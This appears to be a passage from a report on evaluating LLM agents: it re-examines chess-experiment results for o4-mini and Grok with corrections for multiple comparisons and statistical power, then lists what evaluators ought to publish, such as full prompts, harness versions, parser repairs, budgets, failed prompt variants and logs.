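Four of o4-mini's nine differences and three of Grok's pass the threshold. With 18 comparisons, about one would pass by chance if no change had any effect. Allowing for this raises the threshold to about 3. o4-mini's gains from FEN and from having everything in the prompt still pass, as does Grok's loss without legal moves. o4-mini's gain from the list of legal moves and Grok's gain as White are right at the stricter threshold, and the effects of the ASCII board and the earlier moves fall below it.

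Some apparent findings are therefore unsupported. For example, o4-mini's drop of 8.3 points when it wasn't given the legal moves could easily be chance. Grok's result as White is less strange than it looks, because without White's usual advantage of about eight points, the difference is only 1.6 standard errors.

Most comparisons share the same 30 default games, so an unlucky default run would have made every change look good. There is no sign of that, since both models scored slightly lower in the longer runs. Grok's results may have varied more when it wasn't given the legal moves, if many of those games ended in forfeits. But even if none of those games was a draw, the drop in its score would be 2.8 standard errors. The study would have needed about 106 games per setup to have an 80% chance of detecting a true ten-point difference for o4-mini.

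### What to publish

Official guidance on testing agents is still incomplete. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves agent evaluations out of its best-practice document, though it expects many of the same practices to apply. It names reliability, the design of the harness and the configuration of the test environment as extra problems, and refers evaluators to METR's protocol and to a NIST document. NIST released that document as a draft with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and took comments until March 2026. Research papers fill some of the gaps, and together with the experiments on prompts they suggest publishing the following:

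- Full prompts: the exact text of every message, including error messages and hints, with at least one complete turn as the model received it.
- Harness version: the code, the memory policy, and the versions of the model, the game and other software. The memory policy alone changed GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by 36 points. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) gave AgentBench, the best-documented agent benchmark it audited, only partial credit here, because the paper doesn't identify the exact software environment.
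- Parser: the code and any repairs it makes. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), a benchmark about power grids, repairs commands whose meaning is clear but counts every repair.
- Invalid-action rate: a separate figure for each model, for first replies and for retries, along with the rule for what happens after a failure.
- Budgets: limits on tokens, moves, retries and time, and what each run actually used and cost. AgentBench's paper gives the number of turns but received no credit for cost, because it reports neither tokens nor money.
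- Failed variants: every prompt that the evaluator tried, with its score, the number of episodes, and the amount of tuning for each model. Without this, a reader can't tell a good prompt from the luckiest of 32.
- Logs: the raw replies, the actions taken from them, and the seeds. The older software-repair logs of *BudgetBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents' memory, didn't include the models' answers, so scoring them with the official program required new runs. *Harness-Bench* (2026) plans to release the complete record of every run.
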